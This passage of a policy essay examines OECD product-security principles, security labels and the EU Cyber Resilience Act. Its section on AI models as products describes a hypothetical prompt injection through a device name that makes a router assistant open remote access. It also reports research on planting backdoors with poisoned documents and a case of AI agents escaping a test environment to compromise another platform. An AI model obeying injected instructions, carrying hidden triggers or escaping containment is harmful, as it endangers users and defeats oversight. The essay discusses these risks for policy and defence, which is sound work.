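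The advice to begin with voluntary measures is harder to reconcile with the OECD's own analysis. In 2021 the OECD suggested that governments could try this order, but it also warned that few suppliers were likely to follow voluntary guidance in markets with significant externalities and information asymmetries. It had found both problems in consumer devices, which gave good reason to expect voluntary measures to fail for a product like the router. A voluntary stage could still help a government learn which requirements work before it makes them law.

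### If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

From 2017 to 2020, people disclosed an average of 40 new vulnerabilities a day in widely used products, according to the OECD. In 2026 the OECD warned that AI can make security incidents faster and more numerous for both attackers and defenders. AI tools could also find flaws in code faster than people can check the reports and write and test patches.

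If AI tools found many more flaws, the vulnerability duty would be harder to meet. A router firm that gets one report a month can act "as soon as possible." If AI tools sent it 300 in a week, it would have to decide which ones mattered, and most would wait however hard its engineers worked. Private disclosure would also protect users for less time, because an attacker with a similar tool might find the same flaw before the patch was ready.

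The same tools could make the design duty more valuable. If the router firm runs them on its code before launch, it can fix many flaws while it has no customers to protect or old hardware versions to test. Suppliers now have less excuse for skipping such a search than they had in 2022. But checking before launch does little for products that people already own.

### Volunteers as code owners

A large number of reports would be hardest on people who never agreed to provide a service. Suppose two volunteers maintain one of the router's open-source libraries. They are its code owners in de Salins's sense, because they are best placed to repair it. But they have no contract with the router firm and could stop without breaking any promise. They also earn nothing from the firm's sales and may not know that it uses their work.

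The OECD Council recognises that individuals, small firms and civil society organisations have limited capacity to manage digital security risk. Under the "ability to act" test, the router firm would therefore do more of the work, since it chose the library and makes money from it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) makes a version of this binding. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must fix it in its own product and share any fix it has written with whoever maintains the component.

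Sharing fixes is better than sending only bug reports, but volunteers still have to review every fix, and fifty manufacturers might send fifty different patches for one flaw. The volunteers probably need paid help or someone to combine the patches first. The OECD's *Preliminary draft agenda* (2024) lists open source and security by design together in the opening session of a July 2024 forum in Seoul.

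### AI models as products

The OECD says these principles "apply equally to AI models": security by design and by default, transparency about updates, co-ordinated disclosure, and protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also lists features of AI that it says challenge current practice, and these affect some of the principles far more than others.

Suppose the router firm adds an AI assistant, built on another company's model, that can read the router's logs and change its settings. An attacker nearby gives a phone a name that contains an instruction to open remote access, and the assistant follows the instruction when it reads the log. The OECD explains that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, blurs the line between data and instructions, so anything an AI system reads can become a means of attack. A programmer could fix the flaw in the settings page by making the code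 treat all input strictly as data. Nobody can separate data from instructions as reliably in a language model, because it takes in the log and the router owner's requests as the same kind of text.

The firm can filter suspicious names, and the model's supplier can train it to resist such instructions, but a different wording may still succeed. These measures may therefore reduce the vulnerability without removing it. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, cites research in which some attacks could be adapted to other tasks and models. The post also notes that existing disclosure procedures often suit AI vulnerabilities poorly. A researcher who found the attack on the assistant might not know whether to tell the router firm or the model's supplier, and either could reasonably say that the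 other should act.

Security by design changes too, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code that a programmer can review. The same post describes 2025 research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. As few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes. A list of the assistant's software components would not reveal such documents, and there may be no code owner who can remove their effect with a patch.

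The older principles still cover many of the risks from AI. The OECD classes a July 2026 case as a digital security incident under its existing definition. In that case, AI agents under test escaped their evaluation environment and compromised another organisation's platform. Security by default also still works well, because it does not depend on the model behaving correctly. If the router's ordinary software keeps remote access closed until the owner presses a button, the attacker's instruction fails even when the assistant follows it.

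## How governments can act, from labels to the EU Cyber Resilience Act

In a 2021 policy toolkit, the OECD set out how governments can press suppliers to meet these duties. The options range from awareness campaigns to binding law, and the OECD expected most countries to need a mix.

### The OECD's toolkit

Awareness campaigns and training are the starting point, but the OECD does not expect them to solve the economic problem, since even a careful buyer cannot judge a product's code. Governments can do more as customers, because they can insist on certified products without passing a law. The OECD adds that they should follow their own advice, for instance by patching their systems promptly. Procurement mostly influences suppliers that want government contracts, probably most makers of office software but few makers of baby monitors.

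Technical standards and voluntary frameworks describe good practice for suppliers of a particular kind of product, and a label shows buyers that a supplier has followed them. The OECD thought labels could fail if consumers tire of them or suppliers don't bother to apply for them.

Liability, insurance and guarantees work after something has gone wrong. The OECD saw great potential in these tools but wanted more evidence that they work, because products with code do not always fit older legal categories. Liability makes suppliers pay for harm, including harm to strangers, but it can be hard to enforce. To recover its losses from the Mirai attack, Dyn would have had to trace each attacking address to a particular device, prove that the manufacturer had been careless, and sue companies in several countries for a small sum per device. The EU has since extended its product liability rules to software,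 including harm caused by missing security updates, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under those rules, so they would not help a company like Dyn.

Legal requirements before sale are the strongest tool. The OECD thought they could be very effective, but warned that governments might use them disproportionately and that a badly prepared law could soon become obsolete or unenforceable.

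The OECD advises governments to work like software engineers: start with light measures, see how industry and consumers respond, and tighten the measures if they fail. The 2022 Recommendation follows this order, and its tools include audits, inspection tests and certification. But an engineer can replace a bad version of software within days, whereas a law takes years, and the insecure products that people buy in the meantime stay in their homes.

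### How a security label works

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for connected consumer devices in October 2020. The label has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the ones below it.

| Level | What it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default password and a way to receive updates | The supplier declares that the product complies |
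| 2 | Security by design, such as an analysis of likely threats during development | The supplier declares that the product complies |
| 3 | A search of the finished software for known weaknesses | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device | An approved laboratory |

The levels partly reflect how secure a product is and partly how much evidence there is of its security. A careful supplier that pays for no laboratory test gets a level 2 label even if its product would have passed at level 4. A shopper who reads the levels as a simple ranking of security may therefore misjudge the product. Because tests become outdated, the agency limits each label to the period in which the supplier provides security updates, up to three years.

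Singapore's labelling scheme is voluntary for most products, but the government made the first level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers in April 2021, six months after the launch, without waiting to see whether a voluntary label would fail. It treated routers differently because an attacker who controls one can reach everything behind it. Speakers at an OECD forum discussed the label as one response to market failure in connected devices, alongside Japan's NOTICE project, which searches the internet for devices with weak passwords and has internet providers warn the owners. Unlike a new label, NOTICE can help with devices that people already own.

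The OECD's 2021 brief listed Finland, Germany and Japan as countries that had launched labels or were considering them. Finland launched the first of these, a single-level label, in 2019. Germany's label, which began with routers and email services, relies on the supplier's own declaration. The federal cybersecurity office checks that the declaration is plausible and can test the product later. Japan opened a four-level scheme in March 2025, with declarations at the lower two levels and outside evaluation at the upper two.

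The United States has had more trouble. The Federal Communications Commission approved the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the programme. It then opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China, and UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025. A presidential order of June 2025 had called for federal agencies to require the mark on any consumer devices they buy from January 2027, which would have given suppliers a much stronger reason to apply than consumer demand alone.

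There is some evidence that labels affect buyers. In a 2020 experiment by Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, people in the United Kingdom chose between imaginary connected devices. They were more likely to pick one with a security label and said they would pay extra for it. This is weak evidence about sales, because people may behave differently when they spend real money and choose among many products in a shop. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether suppliers improve their products or only apply for labels on the ones that already qualify.

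Suppliers that sell in many countries do not want a separate label for each one. Digital Watch's *Security of digital products* reports that Singapore and Finland recognise each other's labels, and that industry objects less to compulsory requirements than to the lack of recognition across borders. Singapore has since made similar agreements with Germany and Korea; *Defragmenting cybersecurity regulations* (2026) cites the Korean one. Such agreements are easiest between schemes built on the same technical standard. Several schemes use a European standard for consumer devices, which grew out of a British code of practice.

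### The United Kingdom's short law

The United Kingdom followed the OECD's sequence more closely than Singapore did. It published its code of practice in 2018, with 13 voluntary guidelines for manufacturers of connected consumer devices. Too few manufacturers complied, so the government made the most important guidelines law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Since 29 April 2024, suppliers have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for vulnerability reports, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates.

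The Act sets no minimum support period, so a supplier can comply by announcing a very short one. On support, then, the law only gives buyers information. The password rule also protects people other than the buyer, because it removes the weakness that Mirai used, whether or not buyers care about it. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. More than five years passed between the voluntary code and the first day of enforcement, which gives an idea of how long a voluntary stage can delay binding rules.

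### The Cyber Resilience Act compared with the Recommendation

The Geneva Dialogue's *Governance Approaches to the Security of Digital Products* (2021) asked whether one set of requirements could work for all types of digital product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which entered into force in December 2024, is an attempt to create such a set through binding law.

| Duty | OECD Recommendation | CRA |
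|---|---|---|
| Design | Security by design | Risk assessment during design; no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale |
| Default settings | Security by default | Secure default settings; automatic security updates switched on where appropriate, with an opt-out |
| Vulnerability handling | Treat vulnerabilities and co-ordinate with others | Fix them without delay; free security updates; a disclosure policy; a list of components; reports to authorities |
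| Support period | A responsible policy, with no minimum | At least five years, or the expected period of use if that is shorter |
| User information | More transparency for buyers | Month and year in which support ends, given at purchase; a contact for vulnerability reports |
| Conformity assessment | Audits, tests and certification as options | Self-assessment for most products; outside assessment for some riskier ones |
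| Penalties | None | For the main duties, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The OECD Recommendation and the CRA are most alike on vulnerabilities. The CRA's "without delay" is hardly more exact than the OECD's "as soon as possible", and the CRA sets no number of days for writing a patch. But the vague wording matters less in the CRA, because a market surveillance authority can decide that a supplier was too slow, fine it, and order the product off the market.

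The CRA's biggest addition is its required support period. Five years is the minimum, and products that people normally keep for longer, such as routers, should get more. Under EU product law, the relevant date is generally when each unit reaches the market, so a router that leaves the factory in December 2029 would probably need updates until at least December 2034. A firm that counted five years from a launch in January 2027 would have stopped nearly three years earlier. The rule narrows the end-of-support gap but does not close it, because some owners will keep their routers even longer.

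Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. For products listed as "important", such as routers, they can do so only if they follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has accepted as a way of meeting the law. Otherwise they must use an independent assessment body. Firewalls and a few other products always need outside assessment.

### Cloud services and open source

The CRA covers hardware and software with a direct or indirect data connection, including components sold separately and "certain remote data processing solutions", as Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it. Remote processing counts only if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. The server behind a home camera therefore counts, but cloud storage that a company buys on its own does not. Large cloud providers come under NIS2, an EU directive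 on the security of organisations. The CRA also leaves out cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. The Recommendation has no such gaps if its "associated services" include cloud computing in general.

The OECD applies its principles to all AI models, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would cover a model that a company sells as downloadable software but probably not one offered only as an online service. The EU's AI Act has separate security requirements for the most capable models.

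Whether the law should cover software was contentious from the start. In May 2022 DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a technology industry association, asked the Commission to leave out standalone software and ancillary services and concentrate on physical products. That would have excluded Windows when bought on its own, and therefore much of the problem that WannaCry exposed. The final law covers standalone software.

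Open-source developers feared that the law would treat volunteers as manufacturers. The original proposal's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)454* (2022), suggested that charging for technical support could make software a commercial product. The final law exempts open-source software that its developers do not supply commercially. It also creates the category of "open-source software steward" for organisations, such as foundations, that support projects businesses use. Stewards must have a security policy and co-operate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them. The two volunteers who maintain a router's library would normally have no duties under the CRA, and the router firm would remain responsible for what it sells.

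### The timetable and the first reporting duties

The first major duty for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They do not have to report a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. The duty also covers products that were on the market before the law applied.

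If a router firm learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a patch or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Stewards must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Small firms must meet the 24-hour deadline, but authorities cannot fine them for missing it.

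The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the team can delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds. The exception matters because a report may describe an unpatched vulnerability, and each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. The platform was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). With less than three months of reporting, it is too early to judge whether the warnings lead to faster patches.

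Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the standards may not be ready much earlier. The European standards body ETSI published 17 drafts in August 2026 for products such as routers, operating systems and connected toys, and SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reports that ETSI expected final versions by December. But the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists more standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers must comply. Without a usable standard, a manufacturer of an "important" product would have to find an independent assessor while many competitors were looking for one too.

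*Cyber Resilience Act transposition at European level* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for a two-year transition with self-assessment if standards were late. It also asked for reporting to start only in December 2027, which did not happen. The *Digital fitness check*, a German industry paper, regrets that the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package for simplifying digital rules, leaves the CRA's main problems alone. It asks for a postponement, but the Commission's timetable still has the original date. Bitkom's proposed transition seems better than a general delay, because it would help firms that lack a standard without excusing those that have one.

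### Did the OECD influence the CRA?

The Commission proposed the CRA on 15 September 2022, eleven days before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, so the final Recommendation cannot have prompted the proposal. The OECD's 2021 reports could have contributed, since they appeared 19 months before the proposal and the EU takes part in the OECD's work. But the EU had already raised the possibility of rules for all connected products, including a duty of care for manufacturers, in its cybersecurity strategy of December 2020, two months before those reports.

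The OECD and EU texts more likely share a common origin. The OECD's brief says that the British code paved the way for the European standard on consumer devices, and that national policies had become the basis of emerging international norms. Officials in London, Brussels and Paris read the same incident reports and often met in the same working groups. The OECD probably helped spread and refine ideas that the EU then made binding, but the similarity between the texts is not evidence that one came from the other.

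### Cost, divergence and the case for binding law

Manufacturers mostly accept the aim of the CRA but complain about how it works. ZVEI's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the German electrical industry association, supports the goal but criticises the law's broad scope. It also points out that models already on the market must comply if manufacturers want to keep selling them after December 2027. That is costly for a company with hundreds of slow-selling industrial parts. Exempting old models would be worse, though, because a supplier could then avoid the law by never updating its range.

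Conflicting dates cause a more avoidable expense. New EU machinery rules, which have their own security requirements, apply from January 2027, almost a year before the CRA's. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warns that manufacturers may have to go through compliance twice. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) estimates the cost at €250,000 for work such as documentation, software design and double validation, and €300,000 for industrialisation, across up to 30 ranges of machines. These figures come from an industry that wants a delay, but its proposed remedy, a single date, would have little downside for the public.

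Firms that sell worldwide face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025, more than 50 corporate security chiefs called on governments to align their rules, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Advancing international alignment in cybersecurity regulation to strengthen collective resilience*. The OECD counts more than 120 EU laws and proposals since 2020 with provisions on cybersecurity. Its *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations*, published in May 2026, cites a US finding that some security chiefs spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance. The OECD warns that companies may move to places with weaker rules or leave strict markets. It also acknowledges that no study has directly measured how diverging cybersecurity rules affect innovation. The paper's most detailed cost figures are for NIS2, which regulates organisations rather than products.

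These complaints are a better argument against divergent rules than against binding law. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes its own version, and the OECD observes that differences remain as a result. The CRA is a regulation and applies directly in all 27 countries, so a supplier inside the EU has one product law to follow where it could have faced many national ones. However, the CRA creates divergence between the EU and the rest of the world. A Singaporean label, for instance, does not exempt a camera from the CRA, even though Germany and Finland recognise it for their own voluntary schemes. The EU and the United States have said they will negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity, which would help more than another set of shared principles.

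In 2022 the Commission estimated that complying with the CRA would cost about €29 billion and that the law would save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year from incidents. The savings depend on how many attacks better products would prevent, which nobody knows precisely. A stronger argument for binding law is that voluntary measures failed in consumer devices. Cheap cameras still had shared passwords years after free guidance explained how to avoid them, and labels inform buyers, who were not the people whose websites went down. The argument is weaker for business software, where large customers can demand security in their contracts, so a law that covers both was always likely to seem excessive there.
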